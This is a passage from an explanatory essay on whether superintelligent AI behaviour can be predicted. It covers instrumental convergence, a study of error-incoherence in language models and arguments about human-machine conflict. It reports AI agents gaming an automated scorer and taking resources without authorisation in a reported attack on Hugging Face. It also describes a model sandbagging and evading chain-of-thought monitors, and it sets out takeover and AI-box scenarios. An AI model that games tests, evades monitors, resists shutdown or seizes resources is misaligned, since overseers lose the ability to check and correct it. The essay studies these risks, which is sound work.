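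The way AI companies train language models has since made the problem harder. They train a model on a huge amount of text, then reward some kinds of behaviour and hope that it acquires the aims they had in mind. A programmer, by contrast, writes the goal of winning directly into a chess program. Outsiders can read about the aims a company had in mind without knowing whether its model acquired them.

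Bostrom's second way, inheritance, applies most directly to a digital copy of a human brain, which might keep the original person's motives even after becoming far more intelligent. A friend of that person might then predict the copy's behaviour fairly well. Bostrom warned that the copying or the later improvements could easily corrupt the copy's values.

Something similar may happen with language models, since they learn from human writing. According to an argument published on the philosopher Maarten Boudry's blog, an AI system might resist being shut down because people in its training data resist death. On this view, such emulated self-preservation might look exactly like the genuine kind. If this is right, knowing human beings well would help predict even a mind that wasn't copied from a human one, though presumably less and less as training moved it away from human examples.

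### Means that suit almost any goal

The third way works even when people don't know the goal. Suppose explorers found an enormous alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. Even without knowing what it was for, they could conclude that somebody had designed it, and that it moved something around and distributed electricity efficiently, because a great many purposes require energy.

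Bostrom applied the same reasoning to agents, building on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list has five:

- *Self-preservation*: an agent that no longer exists can't work towards its goal.
- *Keeping its goals the same*: if someone changes an agent's goal, the old goal will probably go unmet.
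- *Greater intelligence*, which leads to better plans.
- *Better technology*, which achieves more with the same materials.
- *Resources*, such as energy, matter and computing power.

None of this requires the agent to value survival or wealth for its own sake. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off before it finished.

According to an argument on Boudry's blog, intelligence alone need not lead to this, since a chess program doesn't care whether someone shuts it down just before its winning move. That is true, but the theory doesn't predict otherwise. Arbital lists two conditions for an AI to resist its off switch. It must choose its actions by working out their consequences across many areas of life, and it must know certain facts about its situation, such as that it runs on a computer that people can turn off. A chess program,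 however good at chess, chooses only between moves on the board and has no representation of an off switch.

The conditions also show where the prediction might fail. A system with a ten-second task gains very little from acquiring a power station. One with a goal that people are happy to help with might do best by cooperating with them and asking for what it needs. Convergence is a reason to expect an agent to want resources, but it isn't enough to predict what matters most to their current owners, which is whether the agent will earn them, ask for them or steal them.

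### What no mind could do

Physics limits what any mind can do, whatever it wants. Nielsen made this argument in his 1998 comment, against the idea that prediction is pointless because a dominant AI could do anything. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. Physicists have no evidence that this is possible and good reasons to think it isn't, so they can be fairly confident that a superintelligence would have to wait more than four years for a message from the nearest star beyond the Sun.

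People can also discover new limits without discovering new physics. In 1982, two groups of researchers used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics rules out a machine that makes perfect copies of unknown quantum states. Computer scientists have proved that some problems have no efficient solution on an ordinary computer. One of Nielsen's examples is working out the output of a gigantic circuit from a compressed description of it. A superintelligence could solve small cases, but even moderately large ones would need more time and space than it could obtain.

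Nielsen admitted these limits are arguably not very interesting. They only rule things out, and most of what people fear or hope for from a superintelligence wouldn't break any law of physics. He wasn't sure anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions, which people already forecast badly.

Bostrom went further. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space, with its colonies spreading out in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics sets the upper limit on the speed, but the prediction that it would expand at all relies on instrumental convergence. A mind that wanted only to be left alone to think might stay at home once it felt safe. Bostrom added that if there were many competing agents, economics would make some of their behaviour predictable. For instance, an agent that regularly paid twice what it needed to for computing power would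 probably lose out to its rivals. But he suspected there might be only one agent.

In the same discussion, Max More drew a different conclusion from economics. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of others to change the world, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. He made an exception if advanced robots or nanotechnology arrived first, because a superintelligence with its own workforce would have to wait for fewer people.

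### Whether models fail consistently

The laws of physics apply to a machine whether or not it pursues any goal. Predictions from instrumental convergence require the machine to pursue some final goal consistently, but people don't need to know what that goal is. Forecasts from designers' aims and inherited values require both consistent pursuit and knowledge of the goal. If more intelligent machines turned out to be more erratic, most of the grounds for prediction would be weaker than they look.

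Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this with language models. They divided a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that answers 110 every time has a squared error of 100, all of it bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half also has an average squared error of 100, all of it variance. One that alternates between 100 and 120 has an average squared error of 200, half bias and half variance. The researchers called the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

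The researchers compared bias to a machine that steadily pursues the wrong goal, and variance to one that pursues nothing in particular. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tests included difficult science questions, software repairs and questions about how an AI should behave.

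The clearest result was that errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Hard questions take longer, which might explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question still varied more, although they were right about as often as the shorter ones. Instructing the models to reason for longer made most of their errors slightly more consistent, but this effect was much smaller.

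Model size had no uniform effect on how consistent errors were. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

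Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts. Averaging 32 answers should cut the variance to 1/32 of its original level and leave the bias unchanged. If variance initially made up half of a model's error, it would make up only about 3% of the remaining error. The researchers warned that averaging is often impractical outside a test, because an AI can't average actions such as deleting a file.

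Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI accidents may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. On the project's web page, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM replied that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It is a ratio, so a model that almost never makes a mistake scores close to 1 if its few mistakes are random, while a rock, which does the same thing every time, scores 0. RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models', and that bias from a lack of ability can't be used to predict how a capable machine with bad intentions would behave.

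*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues, argues on theoretical grounds that only a tiny fraction of all possible systems that change over time consistently pursue one goal, so nobody should expect AI to do so without considerable effort. RobertM objects, quoting a reply written by Claude, that systems that produce grammatical English are also a tiny fraction of possible systems, and companies build them because they train for it. Companies are now training hard for systems that can finish long tasks.

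A member of the research team agreed with some of this, writing that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some passages had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. The revised paper calls its measure "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", though it still describes larger models as "more incoherent" in several settings.

The result about long reasoning has held up better, but its explanation is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a longer chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible. If so, the variation might reflect the questions more than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single figure combines several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

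The amount of error matters more than the kind when predicting a smarter machine. Yudkowsky can predict that he will reach the airport because the friend driving him rarely gets lost, whether or not the friend's occasional mistakes follow a pattern. Qwen3's larger models made fewer errors overall and improved fastest on the hardest questions, so it became safer to predict that they would succeed. But it became harder to predict how they would fail on long and difficult tasks. A machine might therefore reach its goal nearly every time and still, on the rare occasions when it fails, cause a kind of disaster nobody had thought of.

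### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from one another, but about 1,200 had found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them.

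Theorists had foreseen this type of behaviour. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Olle Häggström connects it with the theory of instrumental goals and stresses that such goals can be just as dangerous as a sinister final goal that an AI invented for itself. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, compared several incidents from that summer involving models from different companies. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the recurring behaviours included deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources.

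A similar pattern in systems from rival companies is better evidence for convergence than a single incident. It isn't conclusive, because the companies train their models in similar ways and on much of the same text.

The agents' motives were harder to foresee than their general behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI risk for years and was one of the investigators, lists her wrong guesses in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tests. A forecaster who knew that the agents wanted to pass, but shared this assumption, would have predicted cheating and guarded the wrong thing.

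Cotra also had not expected the agents to be so helpful to one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to learn something that might help the rest, even when they had nothing to gain. The simplest version of instrumental convergence predicts the opposite, because an agent that wants to pass its own test has a reason to protect its chances. The agents may have learned from human writing that colleagues help each other, which would be inheritance, or they may have come to treat the group's success as their own goal. These explanations lead to different predictions about what such agents would do if their interests conflicted.

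They also made little effort to hide from people. When they tried to disguise what they were doing, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer. A far-sighted agent that wanted to keep running would have paid more attention to the humans who could shut it down, and Cotra thinks these agents could easily have done so if they had focused on it. Arbital's second condition, that a machine must understand its situation, may be relevant, since the agents may have known about the people at OpenAI without treating them as an obstacle.

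The theory was therefore right about the kind of behaviour, but this was a fairly easy test. Instrumental convergence could have explained both agents that seized whatever they could reach and agents that behaved perfectly to avoid alarming anyone. Predicting which to expect requires further assumptions about what the agents know and how far ahead they plan.

The attack is also hard to call a hot mess, because hundreds of agents worked for days towards the same end. This doesn't refute Hägele and colleagues, who chose tasks where they thought the models had been rewarded for the right thing. They warned that they would expect the bias from a wrong training objective to dominate as models became more capable, because other sources of error would shrink. An agent that works steadily for a passing mark instead of a solution fits that warning well.

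### Reading a machine's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. If the text is honest and complete, people can learn a machine's goals and even its next action from it, without being able to devise the plan themselves. This would remove much of the Vingean uncertainty, just as Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its chosen move if they had seen a printout of it first.

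This advantage seems to be shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests it deliberately underperformed without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. The model's system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

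These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, so they show what it can do rather than how it usually behaves. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

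A drop in flags is ambiguous when the model's reasoning is also getting harder to read. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitors may have missed more of what it did. To the extent that the monitors relied on the chain of thought, the count alone isn't enough to tell which happened. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, such as tests of whether it stays within its permissions. It also says its findings show the need for ways of checking a model beyond reading its reasoning.

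Arbital had listed concealment among the likely effects of a machine being able to understand other minds. A machine that could predict how its programmers would react to its plans would have an incentive to hide some of those plans, and perhaps to disguise its thoughts. Astra has some of the ability this requires, but OpenAI's tests don't show that it has the incentive, because the model was following instructions.

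Astra's design may also make its reasoning harder to read, even without any motive to hide it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI built the model with looped Transformers, a technique in which a network passes its results through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work before writing anything down. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies adopt the technique and take it further, a model's reasoning could become completely opaque to people.

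## Arguments that nothing would be left to fight over

The prediction that humans and machines would have nothing to fight over after a singularity needs reasons, just as a prediction of war does. Writers have suggested five: the contest might be too unequal to count as a conflict, people and machines might merge, there might be plenty for everybody, minds might blend until nobody could say who was on which side, or great intelligence might bring kindness. Hardly anyone holds these views in a pure form, and some of the people who supplied the premises reject the conclusion.

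### A contest too unequal to count

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would develop goals that put it in conflict with people, and that it would crush us. According to the book's description on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site, "The contest wouldn't even be close."

MIRI's *The Problem* gives the reasoning at more length. As a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. In one week they would do nearly two hundred years of research. MIRI expects such a nation to beat everyone else for the same reason a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

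MIRI accepts that physical tests would delay some of this research, and compares the problem to a shopping trip in a car that goes a hundred times faster while the traffic and the time in the shop stay the same. But people already run fewer tests when tests are expensive. Software developers try out several designs a day, whereas the designers of a space probe plan carefully and run cheap simulations first. Every test would seem slow to a very fast mind, so MIRI expects such a mind to plan everything the way people plan a space probe. It might also prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, because small things can build and experiment much faster than large ones.

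MIRI expects any conflict to be one-sided. It thinks the machine would hide, or make itself indispensable, until it could win in one move, and would prepare several attempts in parallel. If ten attempts each had a 20% chance of success and didn't affect one another, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. In practice a failed attempt might alert people, which would reduce the advantage of making several. There might also be no attack to notice. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that very smart machines would rearrange the world for their own purposes, "and we die as a side effect".

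The science-fiction writer Gregory Benford took nearly the opposite view in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity, and thought the few who did would still have to protect their supplies and power against everyone else, since "envy is eternal". He thought physical power would depend on dealing with the people left behind. Vinge disagreed with Benford only on this point, finding it plausible that the new creatures would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially depend on the "stay-behinds". Max More thought a superintelligence would need money and cooperation, and that even a very advanced one would make no dramatic difference beside billions of augmented people and their companies.

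This is mostly a disagreement about how long the machines would need people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that machines would need people at first, according to a review in The Spectator, which also describes an experiment Yudkowsky ran in 2002. Someone played an AI trapped in a box and had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper, through online chat alone, to let it out. The gatekeepers knew the "AI" was dangerous, and it had nothing of value to offer them, yet at least two opened the box. The experiment is slight evidence about machines, because a person played the AI, but it does show that needing someone's permission is different from being under their control, as Vinge's prisoner also illustrated.

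Machines would not necessarily have to be superintelligent to win, either. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with merely human abilities could do it through numbers and resources if they worked together. The essay assumes for the sake of argument that they would want to, and critics of Yudkowsky and Soares tend to press them on assumptions of this kind. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer who agrees with about half of what they say complains that their book proves rather less than it claims. The reviewer says they argue at length for three premises, including the machine's ability to destroy humanity, but hardly argue for two others that are equally important.

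If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about both the machine's ability and its motive, the result of a conflict would be certain, but it would still matter enormously. They conclude that people must not build such a machine, and MIRI wants an international halt. People would also remain dangerous to a superintelligence for as long as they could build a second one with different goals, which MIRI gives as a reason for the first to get rid of them. So even if the contest would eventually become too unequal, that is no reason to ignore it before then.

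### Merging

If people became the superhuman minds, there might be no separate machine side for them to fight. Ray Kurzweil is the best-known supporter of this idea, and his 2024 book is titled *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was the easier route to superhuman minds because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He wrote that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. The best outcome he could imagine was for humans to become their own successors, whose knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice.

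Merging would end the conflict only if nearly everyone merged, and if those who did stayed at peace with one another and with anyone who didn't. Vinge doubted both. Even in his best outcome some people remain unaltered, and he hoped they would receive "benign treatment", perhaps even the appearance of being the masters of godlike slaves. But the enhanced would hold the real power, and the rest would depend on their goodwill, much as they would have depended on a machine's.

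The size of the unaltered group would depend on how quickly enhancement spread. In 1998, Anders Sandberg used mobile phones as an example. In the 1980s, when almost only the rich had one, Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear". By 1998, a large part of the population had one and it had lost its social meaning. He thought the same might happen with other technologies, as long as they spread quickly compared with the arrival of new ones.

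That condition gets harder to meet as progress speeds up. Suppose each upgrade doubles a person's abilities and always takes two years to reach the poorest users. If upgrades come out every two years, the poorest are one upgrade behind and the richest are twice as capable. If they come out every three months, the poorest are eight upgrades behind and the richest are 256 times as capable. In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge expected geography to matter less in future, but thought something like a third world might be spread through every country, "perhaps even city block by city block". He added that this would cause acute social strains.

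Enhanced people might also fight each other. Vinge worried about a "sinister elite". He thought evolution had made human competition deadly, but that much of this deadliness might be unnecessary now that losers can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. A person with vastly greater powers would still have the old instincts, though.

The sociologist James Hughes (2007), in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, also recommended that people augment themselves, to give them a chance against machine minds both economically and "in the event of conflict". He agreed that superintelligent people would need to be friendly too, and hoped that research into the causes of sociopathy and violence would show how to improve human morals along with human intelligence. If that worked, it would resolve Vinge's worry about instincts, but someone would have to decide whose morals needed improving.

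Even a person who merged peacefully might not stay on the human side. If a brain and its attached computer contributed equally to someone's thinking at first, and only the computer's contribution doubled each year, the brain would supply less than 0.1% of the total after ten years. The decisions might then follow the computer's aims more than the person's. Thinking about immortality led Vinge to a similar doubt. He wrote that a mind with a fixed capacity would come to resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, so anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would have to grow. He wondered what fellow feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have with the soul it had originally been.

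### Plenty and departure

In 1998, Damien Broderick suggested that a singularity might make some ancient conflicts pointless, because nobody would bother to steal goods they could make for themselves in a "matter-compiler", a machine that assembles objects from raw matter. He immediately asked whether this was a delusion like that of the cargo cults, whose followers waited for goods to arrive from the sky.

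Machines might also want to be somewhere else. Michael Nielsen pointed out that people and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, since they mostly need different things, and that superintelligent machines might fill a niche that no human occupies. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could travel between components at higher rates. He also described a scenario by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which old-style humans keep the Earth and fierce competition goes on everywhere else.

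In *What about the Singularity?*, the AI researcher Kuipers (2006) imagined a machine leaving on a shorter timescale. He supposed that his laboratory built a machine as intelligent as a person but a million times faster, and left it running from Friday noon until Monday noon. The machine would have had the equivalent of more than 8,200 years to think, and the researchers might return to find that it had decided to leave.

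The main objection to both ideas is that resources are finite, and fast growth uses up even enormous amounts. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun puts out roughly 4 × 10^26 watts, some twenty trillion times as much. If demand doubled every year, it would reach the Sun's entire output in about 44 years. Spreading to other stars would not meet that demand for long, because a civilisation expanding in all directions at a constant speed fills only eight times the volume in twice the time, and demand that keeps doubling eventually outgrows that.

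Abundance would therefore last only if the machines stopped seeking more resources, and theorists of instrumental convergence argue that an agent with almost any large goal can use more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats "races to grab offworld resources" as one of the challenges of superhuman AI, so leaving the Earth might only move the competition into space. MIRI warns that machines copying themselves very rapidly could make the Earth uninhabitable within months through waste and heat alone, even if they had nothing against the people living on it. Vinge qualified his neutron-star remark by adding that second-rate and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in human territory.

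Nielsen's comparison with bacteria is not entirely reassuring either. People and bacteria fight wherever their niches overlap, including in the human body. Vinge described the effort to stay ahead of antibiotic-resistant bacteria as an intense struggle.

In a better version of the argument, machines could have nearly everything and still spare the Earth, which intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same share of a 170-billion-dollar fortune is about 77 dollars, which is why *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* refers to "$77 of sunlight". The essay is mainly a reply to people who think, based on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, that trade would give machines a reason to leave that sunlight to humans.

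Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or mend 100 pumps in a day, while a person can write 1 report or mend 10 pumps. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up a whole report for every pump it mends, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report. If the person mends 10 pumps for the machine, the machine has time to write 10 more reports. It can give 5 of them to the person, and both are better off than if each had worked alone.

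Now suppose the person lives on land with enough sunlight to run a fifth of another machine. Trade earns the machine 5 extra reports a day, but taking the land would earn it 20. Even if a failed attempt would end the trade permanently, the machine would gain on average from trying if its chance of success were more than 25%. If machines became a hundred times as productive, the land would earn the machine 2,000 reports a day, while the person's work would still earn it 5. It would then gain on average from trying if its chance of success were more than one in 400.

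According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, the law of comparative advantage therefore leads a machine to trade with people whose property is already protected by guarantees, but gives no extra security to people without them. Historical cases fit this. *The Sun is big* points out that Europeans in the Americas could have traded peacefully with the inhabitants and left them their land, but the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. MIRI uses the example of horses, which people stopped keeping for work and turned into glue once they had cars.

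This argument rules out trade as a protection for people, but a superintelligence might still spare them out of mercy. A reader of the same essay, also titled *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, complained in a comment that it ignores the strongest opposing argument. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had argued that superintelligences might care a little about people, and Carl Shulman, another researcher in the field, agreed with most of his argument. A machine that cared about people only a millionth as much as about its own projects might still give up one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky and Soares answer, in the *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI is unlikely to care about people even that much, and that people would almost never be the most efficient solution to a problem it had.

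If resources were abundant, a machine would give up very little by leaving people alone, which gives the argument from abundance some force. But the machine would still need some reason to leave them alone, so the argument depends on what machines would want.

### Losers who live on in the winners

A conflict needs at least two parties that last long enough to oppose each other. Vinge argued in 1993 that the strongest superhuman minds might not meet this condition. They would communicate far faster than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them.

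He didn't think this would leave such minds without ethics. He suggested, among other things, that they might distinguish self from others by how much information flows between them. The two halves of a human brain, for instance, exchange signals through some 200 million nerve fibres, and most people count them as one person. Two friends who can only talk to each other are clearly two people, but if they could link their brains as closely as those halves, it would be much less obvious whether they were still two.

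In his 1996 essay, Vinge explained why this might make competition less cruel. He thought that people fear evolution because they picture it among animals, where one creature lives at another's expense. Bacteria also compete and consume each other, but they exchange genes across a vast range of types, so losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. When oxygen poisoned the atmosphere nearly two billion years ago, it drove the bacteria that can't tolerate it away from the open surface, but they and their genes still survive in other places. Companies are similar in some ways. They can merge or split up, and when one fails, very few of its people die and much of what they know stays in use.

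Vinge expected superhuman minds to compete in a way that let the losers keep taking part. If he was right, one mind might defeat another by absorbing it.

His examples show that information can survive a defeat even when the loser doesn't. Bacteria die in enormous numbers while their genes go on. A company that buys a rival for its patents and then dismisses the staff keeps the rival's knowledge, but the staff still lose their jobs. Whether absorption counts as survival depends on what a mind cares about. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, accepted that changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, and called this "death forward". His remedy was for people to think of themselves as processes rather than fixed things. That would help people who could sincerely do so, but anyone who couldn't would still have every reason to resist.

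Vinge's argument also doesn't cover people outside the network. Anyone whose brain had no fast connection would remain an isolated mind, and the old idea of good and evil would apply to them as well as it does today. Such a person could want land, safety or to be left out. A superhuman mind with no fixed boundaries could still deny them any of these, just as a company can take a farmer's field even if it has merged three times since the dispute began.

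Vinge acknowledged that this picture was uncomfortable. In 1993 he wrote that it could be seen as fulfilling many of our happiest dreams, in which people could truly know one another, but also as a lot like the worst case he had imagined, where minds about as capable as a human's become components of larger ones. Some components might only process signals. Others might be very human-like but so dedicated to a single purpose that they would be put in a mental hospital in our era. There might be little open conflict in such a world, since the components wouldn't want anything else, but few people would choose to join it. In the 1996 essay he claimed only that the future "need not be a cruel world".

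### Wisdom and kindness

Another hope is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover how it ought to behave and behave that way. Yudkowsky, then a teenager, defended an extreme form of this view in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He couldn't work out what the ultimate good was, but he thought superintelligent beings would be better able to find it and more likely to act on it. He thought that if they exterminated people, their reasons would be so compelling that the victims would agree, given the same intelligence. He declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity.

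The argument has four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Philosophers call this view moral realism.
2. A superintelligence would find out which claims these are.
3. Knowing them would lead it to act on them.
4. Acting on them would mean treating people well.

Yudkowsky recognised that he was assuming moral realism and could be "suicidally wrong" if it was false. He didn't rely on the last premise, because he was prepared to accept a morality that had no use for people.

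Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in 2012, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If it is right, intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives, even if moral truths exist. The idea draws partly on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that reason can show people how to get what they want but can't by itself give them new ultimate wants.

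A simple planning program shows how a machine's skill can be independent of its goal. One part predicts the result of each possible action, another part scores each result, and the program takes the action with the highest score. If a programmer reverses all the scores, the program pursues the opposite goal with the same skill. More accurate predictions improve its plans for either goal but give it no reason to switch goals. Moral knowledge would make no difference to its goal unless the scores already depended on that knowledge.

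Bostrom had made the core of this point in his comment on Vinge. He called it a mistake to think that a being would "revolt" and pursue some worthy goal once it was intelligent enough, since such a tendency is at most a law of human psychology. MIRI similarly argues that today's systems may answer an ethics test just as their developers would like without having human values. A successful con artist also understands very well what his victims consider wrong, but does it anyway.

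Some philosophers would reply that the trickster only knows what other people call wrong. They hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without having some motive to avoid it. If they are right, a machine that truly understood morality would have some motive to act well. But that motive might be weak, as it often is in people. The machine might also predict accurately what people would say about right and wrong without ever making a sincere moral judgement. It would be just as capable as a machine that did make such judgements, so the objection helps only if superintelligence requires sincere moral judgement, and nobody has shown that it does.

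Other objections hold that the thesis doesn't cover every combination of intelligence and goal. A thermostat can't have the goal of proving a theorem, because it can't represent one, and a highly intelligent machine whose only goal was to be stupid would soon make itself less intelligent. Bostrom's qualifier "more or less" allows for such cases, and they give no reason to expect intelligent machines to be kind.

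A more useful reply is that the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones companies are likely to build. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so the models' goals won't be a random draw from all possible goals. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the thesis as a proof of danger. Those who expect danger need a further premise, such as that useful goals that aren't disastrous for people seem hard to find, because nobody has a way to point a machine at human goals. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* states this premise before disputing the overall case.

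MIRI's first argument for this premise is that most possible goals would be very bad for people, which is weak on its own because training doesn't pick goals at random. Its better argument is an analogy with natural selection, which shaped human brains for a single result, leaving descendants. People nevertheless ended up wanting things that had merely been correlated with that result, such as sweet and fatty food, and then invented junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similar substitutes for the goals that developers intend. But this is still an analogy, and unlike natural selection, training lets developers inspect and correct a model as they go.

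Hughes doubted that machines would keep the goals they were given. One of his slides showed a robot that swears on Wikipedia's entry for "Honor" not to kill anyone today, then leaves to edit the entry. If machines rewrote their own values, the orthogonality thesis would still be true of them at every moment, but good values would be no more secure than bad ones. Theorists of instrumental convergence instead expect a machine to protect its goals from change, which is reassuring only if the goals are good.

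The premise that morality would favour people is also doubtful, even for moral realists. Hughes described experiments in which about 90% of people said they would divert a runaway train from five children towards one person, but about 90% refused to push a fat man into its path to save the five. A strict utilitarian, who cares only about the total good, would push him. Hughes said he wouldn't want a superintelligence that reasoned this way. If utilitarianism is true and a superintelligence could fill the world with beings happier than humans, it might act morally and still get rid of humanity.

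Yudkowsky no longer accepts such a bargain. In "Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans", a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares say they support one day building minds that surpass humanity. But killing everyone who gets in the way sounds to them like "supervillain behavior". They add that a superintelligence might not be conscious in the ways that count, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy the world it made.

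### Good's Meta-Golden Rule

A machine might treat people well for its own benefit, without discovering any moral truth. Vinge credited Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He clearly remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had written it. He found the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is so hard to explain how the rule benefits those who follow it.

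People often benefit from following the golden rule because others can return the favour. A superintelligence would gain very little from a person's gratitude, so its reward would have to come from a still greater mind. Let c be what a machine gives up by sparing people, b what it would gain if a greater mind spared it, and p how much its kindness raises the chance of that. Kindness is worthwhile for the machine if p × b is greater than c. The sacrifice might be very small, such as one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so even a tiny p might be enough.

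An intelligence explosion would supply a greater mind, because each machine in Good's scenario soon has a successor that surpasses it. But the successor has no obvious reason to care how its predecessor treated anyone. The series may also end. If a machine knows that nothing greater will ever exist, it gains nothing by following the rule. The machine before it can foresee this, so it expects no kindness and has nothing to gain by being kind. The same reasoning applies to every earlier machine, back to the first. The rule could survive if no machine was ever sure that it was the last, or if greater minds elsewhere were watching. A machine that could choose its successor's goals could protect itself much more simply.

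Vinge thought that if people managed to follow the rule, it might show something about how plausible such kindness is in this universe. The evidence so far is mixed. People protect some animals that can never repay them, but they also plough up warrens and farm chickens.

### Promising peace in an unknowable world

The five arguments support different senses of "moot", and some of them apply only to part of the population.

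| Argument | Sense of "moot" | People for whom it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality | The result is certain | Anyone living before the machines can do without people |
| Merging | No conflict arises | Those who stay unaltered, and enhanced rivals |
| Plenty or departure | No conflict arises | Anyone holding something the machines can use |
| Blended minds | No conflict arises | Anyone outside the network |
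| Benevolence | No conflict arises | Everyone, if the machines' values have no place for people |

The argument from inequality is the only one whose conclusion isn't peace, and it makes the others more important. If people could do nothing against a superintelligence, their future would depend entirely on whether it had merged with them, left them alone or cared about them. If one of the four arguments for peace failed, the people alive at the time would face a conflict whose result was already certain.

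All four arguments for a peaceful outcome also rely on claims about the world after the singularity. Someone who believes the strong version of Vinge's wall, the view that nobody can know anything about that time, can't consistently accept any of these arguments, because they can't rule out war or extinction.

Not knowing what will happen doesn't make the chances even. MIRI compares that reasoning to thinking that you have a 50% chance of winning a lottery because you will either win or lose. The result also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If every outcome is given an equal chance, peace gets 50% when the only alternative is "no peace", but 25% when "no peace" is split into war, slavery and extinction, although nobody has learned anything new.

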